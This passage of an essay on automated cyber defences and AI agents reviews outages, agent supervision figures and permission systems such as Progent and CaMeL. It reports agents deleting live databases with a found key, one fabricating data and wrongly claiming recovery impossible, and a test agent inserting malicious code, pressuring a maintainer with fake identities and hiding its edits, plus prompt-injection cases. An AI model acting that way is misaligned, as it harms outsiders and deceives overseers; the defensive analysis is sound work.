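Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a change to a database's permissions. Every five minutes, the database produced a file of the characteristics that Cloudflare's machine-learning model uses to recognise bots, and Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine in its network. After the change, the file began to contain duplicate entries, which pushed it past the limit of 200 characteristics that the software reading it could handle. The software normally used about 60. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software failed as a result, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

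Cloudflare noticed quickly but took a long time to work out what was wrong:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the file is the trigger, and work on restoring an old one |
| 14:24 | They stop the system from producing and sending new files |
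| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services work again |

Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so it sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which does not run on Cloudflare's own network, also went down by coincidence, which made an attack seem more likely. To undo the error, the engineers had to stop the automatic process before restoring an old file, because the process might otherwise have replaced the good file with another bad one within five minutes.

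In the second outage, on 5 December 2025, an undo mechanism caused the damage. Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a change to protect its customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The change was incompatible with an internal testing tool, so engineers turned that tool off with a "kill switch", a mechanism for quickly disabling rules that misbehave. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the kill switch reached every server within seconds and triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. The company had used the switch several times before, but never on that kind of rule.

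Websites accounting for about 28 percent of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves were affected for around 25 minutes. An automated alert came after three minutes, and engineers reversed the change 21 minutes later. Using a kill switch changes a live system like any other action, so it can cause harm even though it is meant as a safety measure. It needs testing on every kind of rule that someone might want to disable in a hurry.

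According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the common factor in the outages was configuration, meaning the settings and data that control how existing software behaves. New software had to pass a series of checks, first with employees' own traffic and then with a growing percentage of customers. Configuration changes skipped these checks and could reach 90 percent of the servers within seconds. CrowdStrike likewise released its software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but sent new patterns to everyone at once. At both companies, a change to the data could break the software as thoroughly as a change to the code.

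### A defence that passed its dry run

Railway's failure in February 2026 is a clearer case of an automatic defence choosing the wrong targets. On the morning of 11 February, the company noticed a new form of abuse on its service and wrote a rule to detect it. At 12:35 UTC, engineers ran the rule in detection-only mode. Over reports that this dry run identified abuse accurately and that extensive earlier testing had also found no problems.

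Engineers let the rule act at 14:33. It matched some legitimate programs, including customers' databases, and sent them commands to shut down. At 14:47 engineers noticed that programs were stopping, and at 14:56, 23 minutes after the rule went live, they reversed the change. The reversal was quick, but Railway did not finish restoring the affected programs until 18:31, more than three and a half hours later, partly because so many were restarting at the same time.

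The fault affected about 3 percent of the programs on Railway's platform. Railway had released the rule in stages, but it isn't clear whether this limited the damage, since Over also writes that engineers noticed the fault after the rollout was complete. A staged release only helps if each stage lasts longer than it takes to notice a problem. Railway promised longer observation periods, tests on a wider range of ordinary programs, and safeguards to stop the defence from targeting programs known to be legitimate.

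### Reversing a decision without restoring the service

Three months later, on 19 May 2026, Google Cloud's automated systems suspended Railway's own account, which Railway used to run its dashboard and part of its network. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports that Google had seen a surge of abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned affected users. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) states that the suspension was a mistake and that Google contacted no individual customers beforehand. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) notes that Google has not publicly explained the suspension.

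Google restored access to Railway's account at 22:29 UTC, within 20 minutes of the first signs of trouble, but the outage lasted about eight hours. The account's suspension had stopped Railway's machines and cut off their disks, and lifting it did not restart the machines. The disks were ready by 23:54, but the network was not ready until about 01:30.

Some of Railway's customers had programs running on other companies' machines, which the suspension did not touch. These programs still became unreachable, because Railway's network got its list of where each program was running from a system hosted on Google Cloud, and its saved copy of that list began to expire at 22:35. With the dashboard down, customers also couldn't reach their own database backups. At 02:47, Railway's recovering systems were sending so many requests to GitHub that its rate limits began to block them. These limits were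 a defence, as the suspension had been, and they slowed the recovery.

An estimate of the harm from a mistaken suspension based on the time it takes to lift one would have been wrong here by a factor of about 25 or more. In the rule for deciding whether to act before checking, D has to include everything that happens until the victim is working normally again. The same applies to judging whether an action is reversible enough to authorise in advance.

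How hard an action is to undo can also depend on whether it switches something off or deletes it. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare introduced a routine maintenance job to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the job was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but a mistake in the request returned all of them, so the job began deleting blocks still in use.

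An engineer stopped the job 50 minutes later. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks that customers had brought to Cloudflare, making the services that used them unreachable. The job worked through the list gradually, so three quarters of the blocks had not yet been withdrawn. At the same rate, it would have taken more than three hours to finish the list.

Most of the withdrawn blocks still had their settings, so customers or engineers could announce the addresses to the internet again. Cloudflare had restored about 800 by roughly 20:20 UTC. The job had also deleted the settings for the other 300, so engineers had to rebuild them and send them to every machine, which took until 23:03. Keeping deleted settings for a few days would be a simple precaution for any automated system that deletes things. Tuber and Trumic planned to go further by saving copies of the whole configuration,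 which engineers could restore almost instantly.

### Staged release, health checks and a way back in

Staged release sends a change to a small group first, then pauses before sending it further. The damage from a bad change is roughly the share of the system exposed multiplied by the time needed to notice and reverse it. In November, Cloudflare's automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors. If the file had gone to 1 percent of the network and the test had automatically restored the previous version, only a small fraction of traffic would have failed for a few minutes.

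Problems are harder to detect when they affect only 1 percent of the network, though, and the first group has to resemble the rest. The December error affected only customers who used an older version of Cloudflare's software together with a particular set of rules, so it would not have appeared in a first group without any such customers.

Staging also slows protection. A defence that paused for ten minutes at each stage would have been useless against the Slammer worm. Few threats spread that fast, and Cloudflare concluded after its outages that it rarely needs to change the whole network almost instantly. A company could reserve instant release for emergencies and accept a higher risk of breaking things in those cases.

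Automatic health checks determine whether a staged change should continue. At Cloudflare, each team has to specify in advance which measurements would indicate that its change has failed, and the system reverses the change if they do. The reversal doesn't have to wait for anyone to diagnose the problem, which would have saved most of the time lost in November. Tuber and Trumic also proposed a circuit breaker that stops any process making changes too quickly or too broadly. It could have halted the February clean-up job even without detecting the mistake in the job's request.

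Engineers also must decide what a system should do when it receives a file it can't read. In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that its systems now keep using the last good configuration where possible. Otherwise, each system either "fails open", letting traffic through with less protection, or "fails closed" and blocks it. Failing open is sensible for a bot detector, since a few hours of extra bots usually do less harm than a website nobody can visit. It would be a poor choice for software that checks passwords. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to try to break the detector.

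The last remedy is a recovery path that works when the main system is down. During both of its 2025 outages, Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from reaching tools they needed for repairs. In November, many customers also couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page depended on a Cloudflare product that had failed. Cloudflare has since built backup ways for its staff to access 18 key services. These need careful protection because an intruder could also use them.

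More than 200 Cloudflare employees practised the emergency procedures on 7 April 2026. The company also reported that one of its systems had begun more than 50 staged releases in a single week, so staging is practical as a routine. Cloudflare predicts that it would now catch the November fault after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic, but its announcement doesn't describe a real case in which the new system stopped a dangerous configuration change.

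CrowdStrike added a check that prevents its software from reading past the end of the list, began testing every new pattern, and started releasing patterns in stages. It also gave customers more control over when they receive patterns. The company described these changes 18 days after the crash, too soon to show how well they worked.

Testing a recovery system shows only how it handles the failures included in the tests. Before the Google suspension, Railway had tested the system that directs its network traffic, both in a test environment and with live traffic, and found that it could lose several machines without customers noticing. In May it lost all its machines at Google at once. Railway said afterwards it would spread its databases across other providers so that its services could survive the loss of any one provider.

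## What is different when the fast system is a general AI agent?

Engineers could stop approving each action of a cyber defence because they could count on five things. The defence had a short list of possible actions, such as the four main responses of Microsoft's Defender. Those actions mostly affected the defender's own network. Staff could usually reverse a mistake, and they knew roughly how much harm one would do. The software also followed a fixed rule, which could be wrong but would not lead it to reinterpret its task.

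These conditions never held perfectly. Google's suspension of Railway's account also hurt Railway's customers, and CrowdStrike's customers had to repair many of their computers by hand. But the defences did the most damage where one of the conditions failed. That is a bad sign for general agents, because all five conditions can fail for them.

| Condition | Typical cyber defence | General AI agent |
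|---|---|---|
| Short list of actions | Blocks traffic, isolates a device or disables an account | Runs any command that its tools and passwords allow |
| Effects stay at home | Mostly the defender's own machines and accounts | Can reach customers, other companies and strangers |
| Ready reversal | Staff lift the block or enable the account again | Easy for an edited file with a saved copy, impossible for an email someone has read |
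| Known cost of error | Similar each time, so people can estimate it | The same command can cost nothing or destroy a company's records |
| Fixed rule | Applies the same test every time | Works out for itself what the task requires |

### How closely do people supervise agents now?

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic and mainly concern Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of each turn, meaning how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The user is probably still at the keyboard during a typical turn, but may well have stepped away during the longest ones.

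People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy from approving each step to watching and intervening, which is a move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

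That description seems right, but the interruptions aren't mainly meant to prevent harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and the second was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). An interruption also can't stop an action that finishes within seconds.

When other companies' software acted using Anthropic's models, human involvement was less common on harder tasks. People had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. The exact numbers are uncertain because an Anthropic model classified the actions without access to everything that customers did downstream.

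Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. About half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

Most permission requests are harmless, so a 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. The same announcement describes a more informative experiment, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared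 after 50 or more prompts, barely above the 3 percent of ordinary prompts that users refuse.

The testers worked on somebody else's code in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. Even so, the older research on automation complacency would predict the decline within a session. That decline is also relevant to Ghanem's hypothesis that sampling can beat approving everything. Tired testers who caught 5 percent still did better than a random 2 percent audit would, although neither is a useful safeguard.

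Anthropic published its August figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that the prompts worked badly. OpenAI and other developers don't appear to have published comparable approval rates. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a mode that reviews actions automatically and another that gives the agent full access, so Anthropic isn't the only company moving away from asking a person to approve actions.

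### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building a program with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly deleted the live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, and produced fake data and test results.

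The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. In a post from 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY (2025), Lemkin reported that the rollback had in fact worked. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the mistake would have become permanent. An agent's account of what it did, or of what can still be done about it, cannot replace a record kept by something else.

According to a description quoted by The Stack (2025), the rollback feature returns the whole development environment to an earlier point, including the user's own edits and any changes to the database. Undoing an agent's mistake this way can therefore also erase the user's unrelated work, whereas lifting a mistaken firewall block leaves the defender's other work intact.

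Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving rollback, and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible.

Something similar happened nine months later at another company, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, Crane was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system for trying out changes. A password or key there didn't match, and the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company whose outages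 came up earlier.

The agent didn't have a key for that, so it searched and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this key to add and remove web addresses and didn't know it could also delete storage. The agent used it to delete the volume with a single request. The volume held the live database and the backups that PocketOS relied on. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane told Railway about it publicly within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, businesses no longer had any record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

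Railway recovered the data, though many reports of the incident leave this out. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data was apparently restored in full, and quotes Crane announcing the recovery on 27 April. Abdelwahab confirms this on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters.

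PocketOS was lucky that the agent deleted a whole volume. On Railway's support forum, another customer asked for the same kind of recovery after accidentally deleting the contents of a database. A reply in the thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, called these "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards cover volume deletions. So whether someone can reverse a deletion may depend on which command the agent happened to pick.

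The incident also shows why it is hard to know in advance how much harm an error will do. Deleting a volume that holds only test data does almost no harm, but the same command, sent to the volume PocketOS used, halted bookings at businesses across the country. APL could call a block low-regret after checking whether anyone used the address. To judge an agent's command the same way, somebody has to know what it will affect, and in this case neither Crane nor the agent did.

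When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weaker evidence than the confession Crane takes it to be, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what led to the action. But it does suggest that the model had the rules in its context and that this wasn't enough to keep it from breaking them.

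### An agent that targeted strangers

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it tested seven models in 122 runs of a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in ten of these runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

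In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code, and created fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

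The conditions of the test made this more likely. The institute had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It hadn't told them to stay away from outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear unsolvable to the agent within its intended scope. But the institute notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed.

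The agents acted slowly enough for a person to stop them. Their actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and the institute ended every run within an hour of its first alert. That alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked. The case resembles Heinemeyer's five-day ransomware attack, where people had plenty of time to act but didn't.

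The maintainer had no connection with the institute and hadn't agreed to take part. By contrast, when a defence wrongly disconnects an employee's laptop, the company that chose the software suffers most of the harm and can fix the mistake. The institute could stop its own runs, and it worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. But the last barrier to the malicious code spreading was the maintainer's caution, and if the code had spread, the institute couldn't have removed it from every computer that had installed it.

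### Would the agent have stopped if it had known?

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the test. A fixed rule can also act on false information, but it will act differently when given the correct data. The institute tested whether Mythos 5 would too.

When the record of a long-running agent's task becomes too long for the model, the software replaces it with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated this summary at the point just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They then added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. The model continued from there with simulated tools, so it couldn't harm anybody. In separate runs, the researchers asked it directly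 whether the attack was within scope and would hurt anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit order worked much better than the evidence did, but a 12 percent failure rate is too high for a defence in a company's network.

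Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. Anthropic found the same pattern in September, when it investigated incidents in its own tests. It described biased reasoning about whether the internet was real, and a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

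The largest difference from cyber defence is that a general agent may interpret its limits in whatever way lets it finish its task. It might decide, for example, that an allow list is probably part of an exercise, which APL's rule for blocking addresses can't do. People who set limits for a general agent have to consider this possibility.

The institute also ran 100 simulated scenarios with eight models to see how common the behaviour was. In each, the agent had already failed several times at a cyber challenge and could attack an outsider instead. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, in 32 percent. The other six models did so in at most 8 percent, and two never did. The researchers built these scenarios to recreate the incident, so the rates don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

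Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1, its successor, attempted delivery in only 0.3 percent of runs. However, the newer models also suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement this explained. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave better, or at least differently, when it believes them.

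This also weakens trials in isolation. The machines in DARPA's contest performed differently in the final because the programs and the load had changed. They didn't try to work out whether the final was real. If an agent tries to work out whether a situation is real and changes its behaviour accordingly, a successful rehearsal is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

### What an agent can do that a fixed rule can't

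Agents also have an advantage over simpler software, because they can consider context. Several cyber defences failed because their software couldn't. An automatic rule might block a tax website that the payroll department uses, whereas an agent could look at the site and see what it was. A capable agent doing Cloudflare's clean-up job might have found it odd that the list of address blocks awaiting deletion included every block.

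Context also matters for everyday commands. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one is a leak. A list of permitted commands can't distinguish the two unless it includes the destination, while a model given the destination often can.

Agents can also describe what they intend to do before they do it. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably misunderstood or not to the user's taste rather than dangerous, but users are evidently reading them. A plan is also easier to judge than a line of code because it covers many actions at once and is written in terms of what the user wants. However, approving a plan doesn't cover what the agent does when the plan fails. The PocketOS deletion, for example, began with an unexpected obstacle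 in a routine task.

Unlike firewalls, agents can also stop to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and that on hard tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In 35 percent of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and these figures don't measure how often it should have asked but carried on.

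The incidents suggest that in dangerous cases the agent is often sure of itself, or at least acts as if it is. Having the software ask the model a direct question before each serious action might not fix this. Mythos 5's answers were much better than its conduct, but they became mostly correct only after the researchers had added several pieces of evidence. With the information it had in July, it would probably have given the wrong answer.

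Judgement may well improve with newer models. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back in the simulated scenarios, it was mainly because, according to their reasoning, the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery either, but mostly because it ran into practical obstacles. That is less reassuring, because such a model could become more dangerous just by becoming more capable.

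### Who is making the agent hurry?

A cyber defence has to act quickly because the attacker determines how much time there is to respond, and the defender can't extend it.

Most general agents are fast for a different reason, which is that their owners want them to produce more. Lemkin had asked for no changes. Crane's agent was doing routine work on a test copy, and the institute's challenge had no attacker who would escape if the agent paused. In each case, the harmful action could have waited an hour, or until the next morning, for a person to review it, and very little would have been lost.

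The rule for acting before checking makes the difference plain. For an agent, p becomes the probability that an action is right, and L the cost of waiting for a review. Suppose that an hour's delay costs $50 and a mistaken deletion costs $50,000. Acting at once is then worthwhile only if

p > 50,000 / 50,050 ≈ 99.9%

A defender facing ransomware may accept a much lower p, because L can be as large as D. For an agent cleaning up a staging environment, L is close to zero, so even a very reliable agent should wait.

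It would also be practical to hold only irreversible actions for review. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions taken through its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That would be 16 of the 2,000 actions the group of agents takes each hour. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take about three people, compared with 333 for reviewing everything. The share will be higher in some jobs, since nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where it is fairly easy to keep old versions.

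Some people already let agents work at full speed on things that are easy to discard, and accept a delay to review the step that affects everybody else. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the agent write all his code without asking, often in three or four sessions at once. He turns this off when the agent reviews colleagues' code for him, and checks each review himself. Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished changes in the morning.

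Delay has drawbacks. An agent that reaches a held action at one in the morning may do nothing until its owner wakes up, and a company whose competitors don't hold their agents' actions will be tempted to stop holding its own. Pressure from competitors is weaker than pressure from an attacker, because falling behind a competitor takes months and leaves time to reconsider. Some agents do need to act quickly. Anthropic's sample included agents that appeared to trade cryptocurrency or respond to fires, and an agent that defends a network has the same need for speed as any other cyber defence.

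Holding an action doesn't guarantee a good review, either. Even before they had seen many prompts in a session, the paid testers caught only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. Fewer interruptions would help, but the reviewer also needs to see what the action will do. A reviewer learns much less from "Delete volume 3d2c42fb" than from "delete the live database and all its backups".

The agent can't be the only one to decide which actions to hold, since the agent at PocketOS apparently treated what it was deleting as unimportant. The service that receives the request is better placed to decide. Railway's website waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, but the route the agent used skipped that wait. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. Abdelwahab recommends slowing down destructive actions while letting recoverable ones run quickly.

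This kind of delay doesn't need a reviewer if someone notices the problem in time. Crane noticed the nine-second deletion within ten minutes, which under the new rule would have left nearly two days to cancel it. The delay works less well for a fraudulent payment or an offensive email, because nothing visibly breaks while the action is waiting, and the first person to notice may be the recipient.

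## Can limits set in advance contain a general agent?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke the safety rules in its instructions. It was able to delete the database because the key it had found also worked for deletions. An action envelope only limits an agent if something other than the agent enforces it, either software that the model can't change or the services that the agent uses.

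A model can't send an email or delete a file by itself. It writes a tool call, which is a request that names a tool and gives details such as a recipient and a message, and other software carries it out. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, and that these have a fixed structure, unlike the model's reasoning. A simple program can therefore check each call against a list of rules before it takes effect, much faster than a person could.

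### Rules, credentials and caps

In Anthropic's Claude Code, an allow rule lets a tool call through, an ask rule holds it until the user answers, and a deny rule blocks it. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If a company blocks all commands to its Amazon cloud account, it can't make an exception for a harmless command that only lists files. This is inconvenient, but it means nobody can accidentally weaken a ban by adding another rule.

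Developers can also write their own check, called a hook, which runs before the rules. According to Anthropic, a hook can block a call, but a call it approves still has to pass the deny and ask rules.

Rules work well for an action with its own tool, such as "refund order", but badly for an agent that types commands, because the same command can be written in many ways. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a rule against `git push`, which publishes code, doesn't match the same command with an extra option in the middle. The documentation warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. An agent could get past it without bad intent, just by rewriting a command that had failed.

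Limiting the agent's credentials (its passwords and keys) is more reliable, because the service that receives a request enforces the limit no matter how the agent words the request. At PocketOS, the deletion would have failed if the key had worked only for managing web addresses.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement in the online version of Claude Code. The user's real GitHub credentials stay outside the agent's environment, so the agent can't leak them. The agent gets a substitute that works only with a proxy, a program that passes requests on. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending code only to its assigned branch, and then attaches the real credentials.

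Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and argue that software should check an agent's permission each time it calls a tool, not only when it receives a credential. They relate this to an old security problem, the confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate powers uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, an agent with its owner's full access becomes a confused deputy when it follows an instruction in a stranger's email.

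Spending caps and rate limits restrict the total effect of many actions, so nobody has to judge each one. If an agent can refund at most $500 a day, it can lose no more than that through refunds each day, however badly it behaves. The payment service should keep the count, because the agent might lose track or be running in several sessions at once.

### Which actions should an online shop allow?

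Suppose that an agent maintains a small online shop. The owner could sort its actions as the low-regret method sorts blocks, by asking what a mistake would disrupt, and add the question of whether anyone could reverse it. The figures here are only illustrative:

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read stock levels, orders and customer records | Allowed | Changes nothing |
| Edit a product description | Allowed, if the shop keeps the old version | Easy to restore |
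| Change a price by up to 10 percent | Allowed once a day per product | Small loss if wrong |
| Refund up to $50 | Allowed, up to $500 a day in total | Small loss, and customers dislike waiting |
| Reply to a customer's email | Allowed, up to 30 an hour | Irreversible, but usually harmless |
| Make a larger refund or price change | Held for the owner | Can wait a few hours |
| Email more than 20 customers at once | Held for the owner | Irreversible, and affects many people |
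| Delete a product or order new stock | Held for the owner | Costly to reverse |
| Change the bank account that receives the shop's income | Forbidden | The owner rarely needs to do this |
| Delete backups, edit logs or change these rules | Forbidden | Would weaken the other limits |

Most of the shop's daily work falls under the allowed actions, so the owner might have to answer only a few requests a day. The forbidden actions cause the owner little inconvenience, because a person can do them by hand the few times a year they are needed.

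An agent could cut a price by 10 percent every day without breaking the price rule, but after a week the price would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent, of what it had been. Rules for single actions often fail in this way because the person writing them imagines one action at a time. The owner could fix the price rule by measuring each change against a reference price that the agent can't edit.

### Writing new rules for each task

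The shop's rules can stay the same because its work doesn't change. A personal assistant might book a flight in the morning and sort invoices in the afternoon, and a list of rules broad enough for both tasks would allow too much during either. Progent, a system built by Shi and colleagues, therefore generates a new list for each task. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on the details of a call, such as requiring a particular recipient. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

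A language model writes the first list from the user's request, before the agent has read anything that an outsider could have tampered with. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a list of rules P allows. Progent accepts a new list P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means the new list allows nothing that the old one didn't. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the solver finds that the new list would allow an extra call, the change needs approval.

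For example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's latest email says. The first list allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's own account on the chat service Slack. Allowing the agent to read messages and post to Slack expands the list, so this needs approval. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and Progent automatically narrows the rule so that the agent can post only to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the instruction fools the model that writes the rules, permission to send email would be another expansion, which someone could refuse.

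In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. Shi and colleagues tested Progent against such attacks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time without a defence and 1.0 percent of the time with Progent, and the agent completed about as many of its assigned tasks. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent.

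The test setup automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. Nobody refused the expansions the solver flagged, so its guarantee did little to produce the 1.0 percent result. That result came mostly from the sensible lists GPT-4o wrote. Even its first list, with no later changes, reduced successful attacks to 2.5 percent.

Successful attacks fell to zero when a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject a malicious address. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that this assumption is optimistic. Progent does require human approval much less often than a system that requires it for every action, since only 6 percent of the changes to Progent's rules were expansions.

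Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. If a hotel's web page leads an agent to book that hotel when another would suit the user better, the booking is still permitted. The researchers left two attacks of this kind out of the test. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write permission rules by hand, and that letting a model update the rules creates new weaknesses.

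### When two allowed actions cause a leak

The shop's agent may read customer records and reply to customers' emails. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel went to the wrong house, and asks for the names and addresses of everyone who ordered that day to track it down. The agent looks up the records and sends the list. Each action is allowed, so a program that checks them separately will let both through, and the shop will have given a stranger its customers' home addresses.

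A stricter list of recipients wouldn't help, because the recipient is a real customer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly argues that if an isolated agent may send email at all, a planted instruction can still get it to put sensitive data into a plausible message.

The owner could cap how many records the agent reads. At 50 an hour, copying the records of 30,000 customers would take 25 days, which gives someone time to notice. But a cap high enough for normal work still allows a small leak. Surapani and colleagues call limits on the combined effect of many actions "aggregation bounds", and consider them one of the two main unsolved problems in controlling what agents may do. The other is enforcing rules reliably while the agent runs.

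A data-flow rule deals with the leak more directly by restricting where information may go. For the shop, the rule might require that every customer record used in writing an email belong to the recipient. To enforce this, the software has to track which records went into the email. This is difficult if one model does all the reading and writing, because nobody can tell which of the things it read influenced a particular sentence.

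### Keeping the planner away from the data

CaMeL, a design from 2025, solves part of this problem by dividing the work between two models, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the contents of emails, web pages or files. It writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model reads the untrusted material, for example to summarise it, but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block a tool call that would send data somewhere it isn't supposed to go.

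An instruction planted in an email can therefore distort a summary, but it can't add a step to the program. It can still influence which planned steps run. If the program pays an invoice marked as approved, a false "approved" will trigger the payment.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In their example, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then passed a summary to a third agent to send to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents treated it as data, but the third received it as part of its own instructions, so it also emailed the information to an outsider. To fix this, the researchers made agents send each other instructions and data separately, so that no agent's planning model reads data from another agent.

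They tested both versions on 949 attacks per model, in a multi-agent adaptation of AgentDojo. The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

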